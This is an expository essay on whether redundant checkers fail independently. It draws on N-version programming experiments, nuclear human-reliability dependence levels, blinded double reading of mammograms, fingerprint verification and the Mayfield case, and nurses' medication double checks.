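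Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Another pair failed together 15 times, compared with about 11 expected under independence. This variation fits Eckhardt and Lee's point that their formula describes an average over pairs.

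The students made some of the same mistakes. Several tested whether three points lie on a straight line by using the angle at one of the points. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

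The same mistake didn't always produce the same failures, though. The four programs with the cosine mistake each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but it made more than one of them fail together on only eight inputs. Different mistakes could also make programs fail on the same input. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Reviewers can presumably miss the same error for different reasons too. Anna might miss a wrong voltage because she doesn't know the standard, and Ben might miss it because it sits in a crowded table.

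The extra programs still helped. According to the reply, an average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while an average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about one, by the product rule.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in the reply.

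The critics argued that a better development process would have given a different answer. They cited a UCLA study in which researchers removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them and found only one identical pair among those faults. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, which depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs. They could find no test of this in the UCLA papers. Their reply seems right, because in their own programs different faults caused coincident failures and identical faults often didn't.

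Avizienis and Joseph also called the programs casual classroom work that the students hadn't tested properly. Knight and Leveson answered that their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's earlier studies, though they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They added that nobody had shown more testing removes shared faults. In a 1988 study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, because the people who write tests may overlook the same cases as the people who write programs.

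Another objection was that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left programmers little room to differ, while UCLA's ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson thought their specification left more room, because it was short only from describing just what the program should do, while UCLA's was long partly because it prescribed the algorithms. Similarly, an editor who gives both reviewers a detailed procedure may make each one more thorough, but will also make them more likely to look in the same places.

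Joseph objected that the experiment counted a failure whenever most programs failed, even if they gave different wrong answers that a comparison would have exposed. This is a reasonable point about software, although Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce a usable answer has still failed. Joseph's point doesn't help the editor, because when Anna and Ben both miss an error, neither writes anything, and comparing their copies won't reveal it.

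The best evidence against the critics is a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson report that the group, which included Kelly and used a method close to UCLA's, reached the same conclusion as they did. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

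Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one fairly small program written by students, and said that the result might not extend to other programs. They did not conclude that N-version programming doesn't work. Their experiment shows that separation alone can't guarantee independence, even among people 3,000 miles apart, but it doesn't supply a value of r for people checking manuals.

### Levels of dependence in nuclear plants

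Engineers who assess nuclear plants often have no data on how failures coincide, so they have to estimate it. The draft THERP handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), shows how far off an assumption of independence can be. In its example, an operator has to open two valves and has a 1% chance of failing to open each. If the failures are independent, his chance of failing on both is 1 in 10,000, but if he is certain to fail on the second valve whenever he fails on the first, it is 1 in 100.

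THERP applies the formula from the opening section at five levels of dependence, where k is again the second action's ordinary failure rate. Yang and Park give the five versions, which are equations 10-14 to 10-18 in the final handbook.

Swain and Guttmann's example of a backup diesel generator shows what the levels mean for a checker with a 10% miss rate. Every Monday a technician takes the generator offline to test it, with a 1% chance of forgetting to put it back online. An inspector then checks the generator, with a 10% chance of missing the mistake. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the generator stays offline after a test. The table shows how this chance changes if the inspector's 10% miss rate holds only when his failure is independent of the technician's.

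| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the inspector misses the technician's error | Generator left offline, per 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 229 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 550 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of a manual's errors, the same formulas give the share missed by both as 1% at zero dependence, 1.45% at low, 2.3% at moderate, 5.5% at high and 10% at complete.

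Even with "low" dependence, the result can never fall below 5%. An inspector who ordinarily misses 1 error in 1,000 would miss about 51 in 1,000 of the technician's errors. For very careful people, nearly all of the estimated remaining risk comes from the dependence level the analyst picked.

Analysts pick the level of dependence by judging factors such as how closely the two tasks are related and how near they are in time and space. Swain and Guttmann thought it better to measure the conditional failure rate directly, and hoped others would verify their "speculations". The manual with half easy and half hard errors has a dependence of 37.5%, between moderate and high, even though its two reviewers never met. An analyst who looked only for contact between the reviewers would probably have rated their dependence as zero.

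THERP's five levels also don't cover reviewers who complement each other, because the scale starts at zero dependence. Anna and Ben, who have opposite weaknesses in chemistry and wiring, have negative dependence. Yang and Park likewise set any negative value to zero when they estimate dependence from data.

In a newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts identify how one failure changes the context of later actions, then use those changes to calculate how likely those actions are to fail. This takes more work than picking one of five levels, but it requires the analyst to name a mechanism.

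### Conditions for independence

Editors also have to consider why reviewers might miss the same errors, because they can rarely confirm independence by experiment. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The same problem arises, less severely, with good reviewers. Suppose an editor plants 100 errors to test two reviewers who each miss 5%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, they will both miss about two of the errors on average. But in about one trial in nine, they will have no joint misses, and the editor may wrongly conclude that they are independent.

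The most familiar condition is that Ben must not see Anna's result, which guards against the confirmation bias ISMP is concerned about. If he can't see her marks, his chance of missing any given error doesn't depend on whether she missed it. Eckhardt and Lee's derivation assumes this condition and still produces a variance term, so the editor needs the other conditions as well.

Reviewers also need separate sources. If Anna and Ben check the manual's pressures against a data sheet with a misprint, both will pass the wrong figure, however carefully they read. The 20 errors in the earlier table that nobody finds are of this kind, and adding reviewers who use the same data sheet won't help. Swain and Guttmann describe a similar case in nuclear plants, where one badly adjusted piece of test equipment can spoil the calibration of several sensors.

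The sources reviewers work from have to differ in origin as well as appearance. Kelly and Avizienis gave programmers three specifications in three different languages, but the same person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson called the specifications' independence "syntactic only". A team led by Ramamoorthy wrote two independent specifications and compared them, which exposed faults before anyone had written a program. An editor could likewise compare two independently written data sheets before hiring either reviewer.

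Littlewood and Miller argue that giving reviewers different methods or training addresses gaps in knowledge they would otherwise share. One reviewer might recalculate every figure while the other traces every wire on the diagram. Experience is a poor substitute for these differences. The most experienced real-time programmer in Knight and Leveson's study had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other students' programs.

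Training can make each reviewer better but the pair worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, which become more reliable with debugging but may also become more alike. Suppose Anna and Ben, with their opposite weaknesses, take the same course, after which both miss 10% of chemistry errors and 50% of wiring errors. Each one's miss rate falls from 40% to 30%, so an editor who measured only individual scores would see an improvement. But the share of errors that both miss rises from 7% to 13%, because Ben has picked up Anna's habits and now misses wiring errors he used to catch.

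Tiredness, noise or a deadline can make the same pages hard for both reviewers. Swain and Guttmann describe operators who scan their displays most actively at the start of a shift, then quickly become less likely to notice a fault because of fatigue and expectancy. If Anna and Ben both read from the front of the manual, they will both be tired by the last chapter. Suppose each misses 20% of the errors in the half they read fresh and 50% in the half they read tired. If they read in the same order, 14.5% of errors survive. If Ben starts from the middle and reads the first half last, 10% survive, with no extra work.

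Yang and Park's simulator data are only weak evidence about when separate reviewers will miss the same errors, because one student performed both actions in each pair. The estimated dependence between the two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when they took place in different areas of the control display. But it was about 28 points higher when they involved different kinds of mental activity, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it are parts of one task.

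Finally, each reviewer has to be individually responsible for the whole work, or social loafing can set in. Anna and Ben are more likely to relax on the same dull parts than to relax evenly, which would raise their miss rates but could leave their misses independent. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are in the appendices, and each reviewer skims those pages, assuming the other will read them properly. If each misses 90% of the errors there and 30% elsewhere, about 23 errors survive, compared with 9 if both had read the appendices as carefully as the rest. The editor can discourage this by asking both reviewers to sign for every chapter and planting a few errors in the appendices to see who reports them.

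## Whether seeing the first reader's result changes the second reading: mammograms and fingerprints

To decide whether to show Anna's marks to Ben, an editor could try it both ways on many manuals and count the errors that reached print. Breast screening programmes have done something close to this on a far larger scale. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Many of the cancers they miss, called interval cancers, are found before the woman's next screening, so researchers can estimate a miss rate without planting errors.

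Their usual measure is programme sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. This measure is imperfect because some interval cancers were invisible or absent at screening, and some missed cancers are not found until the next round. But these flaws should affect blinded and non-blinded reading about equally.

### A Dutch programme that alternated every month

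Between July 2009 and July 2011, a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands switched month by month between showing the second reader the first reader's decision and withholding it. Cooper and colleagues, whose English study is described below, found no other study that directly compared the two arrangements in a screening programme.

The programme did not arbitrate disagreements, and referred a woman to hospital if either radiologist wanted to recall her. The second radiologist read 44,491 mammograms without access to the first's result and 42,996 with access to it.

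| | Blinded | Non-blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women referred | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False positive referrals | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 screens | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

The miss rate was therefore about 17% with blinding and 24% without, a large difference for a change that adds almost no reading time. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the difference in cancers found per 1,000 screens was not (p = 0.14). These results can differ because the number of cancers found depends partly on how many women happened to have cancer in those months, while sensitivity counts only the women who turned out to have it. The sensitivity figures are based on fewer than 800 cancers, and a rough calculation puts the true gain anywhere between 2 and 13 percentage points.

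Blinding also produced 4.4 more referrals per 1,000 women, for 0.9 more cancers found at screening. That is about four false alarms per extra cancer, about the same ratio as among the programme's referrals in general. Some of the false alarms led to biopsies. Cooper and colleagues report that ultrasound-guided biopsies that found no cancer rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and X-ray-guided ones from 4.7 to 5.9.

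The referral rule also limits the possible explanations. Any woman the first reader recalled went to hospital whatever the second reader thought, so the second reader could affect the outcome only by recalling a woman the first had passed. If seeing the first decision caused the drop in sensitivity, it must therefore have made second readers less willing to contradict a "normal" reading.

The referral rate was half a percentage point lower without blinding. In the 99,013 later Dutch screens from the opening section, all of them blinded, the second reader added only 0.6 points to the recall rate. If second readers in the earlier study added about as much when blinded, they would have had to add almost nothing when they could see the first decision to account for the whole gap. That is possible, but it would be a very large effect, and some of the gap may have had another cause. For example,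 the first readers presumably also knew which months were blinded and may have behaved differently.

### An English study of a million women

Cooper and colleagues used records from 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014 to look for what M. J. Smith's 1967 monograph on radiology called "alliterative error". Smith thought that a radiologist who reads an earlier opinion before forming his own tends to repeat it, overlooking the same abnormalities and making too much of the same harmless features.

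English breast screening centres send disagreements between the two readers to arbitration. The centres were not assigned to blinded or unblinded second reading. Fourteen mostly blinded the second reader to the first reader's opinion, 23 mostly didn't, and six did some of each. Overall, the second reading was blinded for 34% of the women.

| | Blinded | Non-blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls, after a first-reader recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
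| Second reader recalls, after a first-reader "normal" | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The top two rows are a statistical model's estimates for a woman of average age at her first screening. The raw counts for all women show the same pattern. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. When the first reader's result was normal, the second reader recalled about 1.7% of women, whether blinded or not.

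So only half of Smith's error appears in the English data. Second readers seem to have copied some recalls, but a visible "normal" did not stop them from recalling women. One possible reason is that a recall is more informative than a "normal". First readers pass about 95% of women, so a second reader already expects a normal mammogram. But about 15% of the women whom first readers recalled had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% of all women screened, so a sensible reader who learns of a recall will look harder and may find something to agree with. This is a guess, because Cooper and colleagues didn't observe how the readers used the first opinion.

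If Ben behaves like these readers, he finds errors in the statements Anna passed as well as he would on a clean copy. Her marks only make him more likely to endorse her false alarms.

### Whether blinding caused the differences

The centres that blinded their second readers may have differed in other ways. The clearest sign is that first readers, who had no earlier opinion to influence them, recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was going to be blinded and 5.35% otherwise. That gap of 0.26 percentage points is larger than the 0.20-point gap in recalls after arbitration, so differences between centres could account for the whole gap after arbitration. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers might act differently when they know a colleague will see their decision.

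Copying could also account for all of it. First readers recalled 39,407 women in the non-blinded group. If copying raised agreement on those women by 5.6 percentage points, about 2,200 of them skipped arbitration as a result. Arbitrators upheld only about a fifth of disputed recalls, assuming that every recall both readers agreed on went ahead, which wasn't so at every centre. At that rate, they would have stopped nearly 1,800 of the 2,200 recalls, or 0.24% of all women in the group.

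Among the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres, blinding was associated with 12% lower odds of recall, close to the 13% that Cooper and colleagues estimated for a previously screened woman of average age in the whole sample. This makes it a little less likely that differences between centres explain the result, but differences between readers still could, because the readers chose the setting themselves.

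The copying of recalls is harder to explain away than the drop in recalls. Second readers at the non-blinded centres recalled neither fewer nor more of the cases that the first reader had called "normal". They should have recalled fewer if readers there simply had more similar habits, and more if readers there were all quicker to recall.

The English result for sensitivity is fairly precise because it rests on nearly 12,000 cancers. Allowing for chance, the figures are compatible with blinding raising sensitivity by about one percentage point or lowering it by slightly more. A gain of seven points, as in the Netherlands, looks very unlikely in England unless some other difference between the groups hid it.

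### Why the two countries might differ

The combination rule explains part of the contrast, because it decides which kind of copying matters.

| What the second reader copies | Every disagreement leads to a referral | Disagreements go to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| A recall | No change in who is referred | More recalls, because fewer cases reach the arbitrator |
| A "normal" | Fewer referrals and more missed cancers | Fewer cases reach the arbitrator, and some cancers may be lost |

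The English readers copied the first reader's decisions to recall. Copying those decisions would have changed nothing in the Dutch programme, so any harm there had to come from copying "normal" results.

The Dutch team later tested the rule on its own cases by having a third reader review the disagreements and decide which women to recall. Cooper and colleagues report that this hypothetical arbitration would have cut recalls to 2.2% with blinding and 2.3% without. Sensitivity would have been 76% with blinding and 72.7% without. That is a gap of about three points, compared with about seven under the other rule, from the same mammograms and the same two opinions.

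The gap shrinks because blinding works partly by producing disagreements, and an arbitrator dismisses some of them. Arbitration would have reduced the cancers found from 7.4 to 6.8 per 1,000 screens with blinding, and from 6.5 to 6.3 without it. This was a retrospective exercise in which the arbitrator's decisions affected no patients, and Cooper and colleagues consider it inconclusive about cancer detection. But it suggests that an editor who separates two reviewers and then lets a sceptical third person settle every dispute will lose some of the benefit of separating them.

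The rule's direct effect on the numbers can't explain everything, because the second readers also seem to have behaved differently. English readers who saw a "normal" result were just as willing to recall the woman, while Dutch readers apparently weren't. Perhaps the rule influenced their decisions. A Dutch radiologist who saw that a colleague had passed a woman knew that a recall would overrule the colleague and send the woman to hospital, whereas an English reader in the same position was only asking for another opinion. Blinded readers in either country couldn't tell whether they were overruling anybody. This explanation would be worth testing, since an editor can choose what a single objection leads to.

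Results from one form of double reading don't automatically apply to another. In *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020) sort the evidence by the version each study used. The term "independent" can be misleading in the Dutch literature, where some papers use it for non-blinded reading.

### What the second reader adds, and what both readers miss

The choice between blinded and non-blinded reading matters only if the second reader finds cancers that the first reader misses. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Of the 7,055 cancers that screening found, the second reader spotted 627 (8.9%) that the first had missed.

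The first readers alone recalled 4.76% of women. Recalling every woman whom either reader picked out would have raised that to 6.19%, or about 18 more recalls for each of those 627 extra cancers. Arbitration brought the rate down to 4.08%, so the programme found more cancers than the first readers alone while recalling fewer women. However, these first readers knew a colleague would follow them, which may have changed how they read.

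The extra cancers were also milder on average. About 31% of them, compared with 22% of the others, were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. The invasive ones were smaller, at 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm. Finding these cancers early may save lives, or it may mean treating women for something that would never have harmed them. An editor could face a similar question if most of the errors Ben adds to Anna's list are trivial.

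Cooper and colleagues' counts also allow a rough estimate of r, the correlation between two reviewers' misses. Among women whose second reader was blinded, 4,123 cancers were found at screening or in the next three years. The first reader's recalls included 3,066 of the cancers found at screening and the second reader's included 3,226, so they missed 1,057 and 897 respectively. If their misses had been independent, both readers would have missed about 230 cancers, but 768 were not detected at screening, which gives an r of about 0.72.

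For the non-blinded readers, the same calculation gives 0.73. Hiding the first opinion barely changed how much the readers' misses overlapped. Both figures are probably too high as measures of human error, because they include cancers that nobody could have seen and some that one reader recalled but the arbitrator dismissed. They still fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory, since some cancers are much harder to see than others.

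These numbers also provide a test of Polya's method for estimating the remaining errors from two overlapping lists. Of the cancers found at screening with a blinded second reader, one reader recalled 3,066 and the other 3,226, and both recalled 2,937 of the same cancers. Polya's formula gives a total of 3,066 × 3,226 / 2,937, or about 3,368. Screening had already found 3,355, so the formula predicts about 13 more.

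### Readers who can choose to look

In Scotland, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it, and a third reader arbitrates if the two disagree. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examines 83,265 sets of mammograms read this way between 2015 and 2020.

In Scotland, second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who had more experience than they did, and less likely to agree with one who had less. This is good evidence that the first reader's result influenced the second reader, because a veteran and a new reader who judged mammograms independently should agree equally often whichever of them went first.

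Yet how often a pair agreed was not significantly related to how many cancers they found or how many women they recalled. Pairs who agreed less made more work for the arbitrator. The Scottish researchers suggest that being able to see the first reader's result may help newly qualified readers. They also warn that it might lower cancer detection, though they didn't observe this.

Deferring to a senior reader is reasonable if that reader is usually right, which may be why the influence did no measurable harm. Deference works worst when the senior reader has missed something that the junior one saw. An editor with one experienced and one new reviewer could reduce this risk by having the new one read first, before there is another opinion to defer to.

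### Fingerprint examiners working separately

A second fingerprint examiner's role differs slightly from a second mammogram reader's. After one examiner compares a crime-scene print with a known person's print and reaches a conclusion, a second examiner, called the verifier, checks it. In most laboratories, the verifier knows what the first examiner concluded.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested 169 examiners who didn't know each other's conclusions. Each examiner received about 100 pairs of prints that were meant to be difficult. The pairs from different people were close look-alikes found by an FBI computer search.

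Five examiners made a total of six false identifications, in which they matched prints from two different people. No other examiner made the same mistake on the same pair. Ulery and colleagues conclude that blind verification should be highly effective at catching such errors.

That is encouraging, but six errors are very few. Other examiners compared those six pairs 143 times in all without repeating an error, which means the true chance of a repeat could still be as high as about 2%. The overall rate of false identifications was only 0.1%, so examiners could still be up to 20 times more likely than usual to misidentify a pair that another examiner had already misidentified.

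Examiners far more often made the opposite mistake, a false exclusion, which means deciding that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. The rate was 8.8% for the 72 examiners whom Ulery and colleagues tested again seven months later. If examiners' mistakes were independent, a second examiner would repeat 8.8% of these false exclusions, but Ulery and colleagues estimate the real figure at 19%. That corresponds to an r of about 0.11, far below the figure for mammograms. Two examiners working separately would then both wrongly exclude 1.7% of same-finger pairs, compared with 0.8% if their mistakes were independent.

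The retest also shows how well examiners catch their own errors after a long break. They repeated 30% of their false exclusions and so caught 70%, while a different examiner caught 81%. Part of the difference arose because a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a colleague picked at random was likely to be better.

Ulery and colleagues showed how well separate examination can work. They had no group of verifiers who could see the first decision, so they could not measure how much worse such verifiers would have done.

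### The Mayfield case

In the FBI's most famous fingerprint error, three examiners checked a match knowing that another examiner had already made it. After the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a plastic bag found in a van. A computer search produced a list of similar prints, and an examiner named Green decided that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match. The unit chief, Wieners, reviewed it and agreed, as did Kenneth Moses, an expert whom a court later appointed. All four were wrong, and Spanish police eventually traced the print to a man named Daoud.

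Seven outside fingerprint experts called in by the FBI said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" Massey's and Wieners's examinations. But the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found insufficient evidence that the verification procedures had biased Massey. He had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and colleagues said he wouldn't have let another examiner's opinion sway him. He also declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, so nobody could reconstruct his reasoning. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him, but he wasn't acting as the official verifier.

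The investigators put more weight on causes that would have affected anyone. Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were remarkably alike, with as many as ten ridge details in similar positions, and a computer search of a huge database is designed to find the closest prints, including wrong ones. Green had also charted five more details that weren't in Daoud's print. The investigators concluded that he had seen them in Mayfield's print and then read them into blurred parts of the print from the bag.

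The investigators considered Moses important evidence that the procedures weren't to blame, because he made the same mistake with no FBI colleagues to please. But he had been appointed to review an identification, so he knew the FBI had made one. In his account of the error, he described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake shows that an examiner could make this error without workplace pressure, but not that he would have matched the prints without knowing what the FBI thought. The evidence from Massey and Wieners can't settle that question either.

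The Spanish police also knew the FBI's answer, but in April they told the FBI that they disagreed. The FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" and didn't give the prints to a fresh examiner.

The laboratory's routine record is more suggestive than the Mayfield case. Wieners told the investigators that he had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Other examiners said verifiers almost never declined to confirm an identification. In Ulery and colleagues' test, other examiners who did not know the first answer reproduced only 85% of the identifications the first examiner had found easy or moderately hard, and 55% of the difficult ones. Most of those who disagreed called the comparison inconclusive or thought the print was too poor to use.

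Some of that contrast has innocent explanations. The test prints were harder than everyday ones, supervisors may have settled some disputes before they reached Wieners, and examiners who expect a check may hold back doubtful identifications. But those reasons are unlikely to explain the whole difference between frequent disagreement and almost none. Verifiers who see an identification probably confirm some they wouldn't have made themselves. Most of those identifications will be correct, so the habit can last for years without anybody noticing a problem.

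The FBI announced that it would introduce blind verification with decoys, which are pairs of prints that don't match. The decoys matter because a verifier who receives only identifications to confirm can guess the first examiner's answer without seeing it. Ben could likewise guess that Anna had found errors in a chapter if the editor sent him only chapters in which she had.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* recommended giving new examiners any print that another laboratory disputes. The investigators also wanted examiners, where feasible, to record what they see in the crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's. This record would show which details an examiner found unprompted and which were added only after the comparison, though it wouldn't hide a colleague's conclusion. The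 investigators conceded that making such a record for every computer search could waste time, because many searches end without an identification.

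## Whether two people check as carefully as one: medication double checks

Two people checking a medication on a hospital ward usually stand side by side, whereas the two readers of a mammogram may never meet. Being together makes it harder for the checkers to keep their judgements separate and easier for each to leave some of the work to the other.

Before giving certain drugs, two nurses have to confirm the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, time and route (by mouth or into a vein, for example). In an independent double check, each nurse goes through the list alone, from the prescription to the amount in the syringe. If the first nurse reveals an answer to the second at any step, it becomes a "primed" check.

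Even a few words from the first nurse can prime the second nurse's check. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, quote a hospital safety officer who thinks nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" Another officer said many staff don't realise they have to check the drug against the prescription, not against what the first nurse says the patient needs.

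Hospital policies don't help much. Halligan and colleagues collected them from 82 of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. All 82 required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required them for every drug given to a child. 63% said the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters. Of the 48 safety officers who answered a survey, 4% thought staff always followed the policy. The most common answer, given by a third, was "some of the time".

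*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, which covers 14 studies, lists the reasons nurses skip or shorten the check: interruptions, no available second nurse, a heavy workload, a belief that the drug is low-risk, and crowded medication rooms. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems all seemed to help, though only four of the studies looked at ways to improve adherence. Many studies count a check as done if somebody documented it, so a hospital could raise its measured adherence without making its checks more independent.

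### What observers saw in Sydney

In 2021, a team led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University in Sydney published a large study of double checks on real wards. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, uses it to argue that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. The researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Trained observers recorded what the nurses gave and how they checked it. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find the errors.

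Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and included a flow chart showing each nurse's role. Only 36 of those doses (1%) got one, and 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. The other 92.5% got a primed check, meaning that a nurse called a colleague over as required, but the two talked rather than checking independently.

These primed checks made no detectable difference. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Those rates are high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% lower and 21% higher. The range is wide because only 231 doses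 went without a full check. The study can't rule out a useful benefit from primed checks, but it would probably have detected a benefit close to the size hospitals expect.

The result was different when the policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check. This applied to 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, and nurses asked for a check on 416 of them. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nearly all of these checks were primed too.

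Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and her colleague looks harder because the request is unusual. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask, which fits that explanation. But nurses who ask for checks may be more careful in ways the observers didn't record, in which case they would have made fewer errors anyway. If the first explanation is right, Ben would be more helpful to Anna, the first reviewer of the technical manual, if she asked him about a voltage she doubts than if she handed him every page.

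The study says almost nothing about independent checks, because the observers saw only 43 of them among 5,140 doses.

### Two readings of the earlier research

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. Across the reviewed studies, that rate ranged from 52% to 97%. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that double checks reduce errors.

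ISMP reached a more favourable conclusion from the same research. In its reply, it counted seven studies that compared error rates and said that all seven had found fewer errors with double checks. Koyama's team had asked whether each result was statistically significant, while ISMP looked at whether it favoured double checks. ISMP's method has some merit when studies are small, because a real effect can fail to reach significance in each one. If double checks did nothing, seven unbiased studies would all favour them only once in 128 times.

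But these studies may well have shared biases. Five of the 13 relied at least partly on nurses' own reports, which leave out the errors nobody noticed. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The Sydney team found between 35 and 72 errors per 100 doses, over a hundred times as many. Studies that differ this much in what they count as an error are hard to combine, even if they all find an effect in the same direction.

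Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomised pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case. Pairs who double-checked caught more errors but still missed many. ISMP notes that double checking helped more with catching a wrong vial than with catching an error in a weight-based dose. In some pairs, the second nurse talked the first out of a justified concern.

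A smaller simulation at a British children's hospital found a larger benefit. Its 21 nurses caught 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) when working alone and 37 of 42 (88%) when working in pairs. If two nurses each catch 64% and their misses are independent, the product rule from the opening section predicts that together they will catch 87%, very close to the observed rate. But with only 42 planted problems in the paired condition, the pairs' true rate could be from about 75% to 95%.

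### The 2026 trial

In March 2026, Westbrook's team published a larger randomised simulation in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part, two in each of 41 two-hour sessions. Every nurse prepared and gave sets of drugs with planted errors, using both single checks and independent double checks in random order. The researchers also randomised which set of drugs went with which type of check. Altogether, the nurses had 640 chances to detect an error.

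Participants detected 66.3% of errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. The trial's reported 11% higher detection rate is a relative increase, although the gap between the two percentages also happens to be about 11 points. The raw ratio of 77.7 to 66.3 is 1.17, or 17% more errors detected. The trial's ratio of 1.11 comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect of double-checking while holding other influences constant. For example, if the pairs happened to get slightly easier errors, the model would adjust for that. A ratio of 1.11 would raise detection from 66.3% to about 74%, a gain of seven points. The plausible range for the ratio, 1.01 to 1.21, runs from almost no benefit to a substantial one.

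The benefit depended heavily on experience. The table compares the trial's results with the detection rate the product rule predicts if two nurses each check as well together as they do alone and miss errors independently. The predictions are calculated from the single-check figures and are not part of the trial.

| | Single check | Predicted for two independent nurses | Independent double check |
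|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Early-career nurses (under five years) | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

Experienced nurses came close to the prediction. Allowing for chance, their true detection rate with double checks lay between about 77% and 87%, so their misses could have been fully independent. Early-career nurses fell far short of the prediction, detecting slightly fewer errors with a second nurse than without one. The adjusted ratio of 0.98 means that the second nurse most likely made no difference.

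Subgroup results often fail to replicate, and this one rests on 82 nurses. But a rough calculation that treats the two groups as separate samples gives a probability of less than 1% that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the adjusted ratios.

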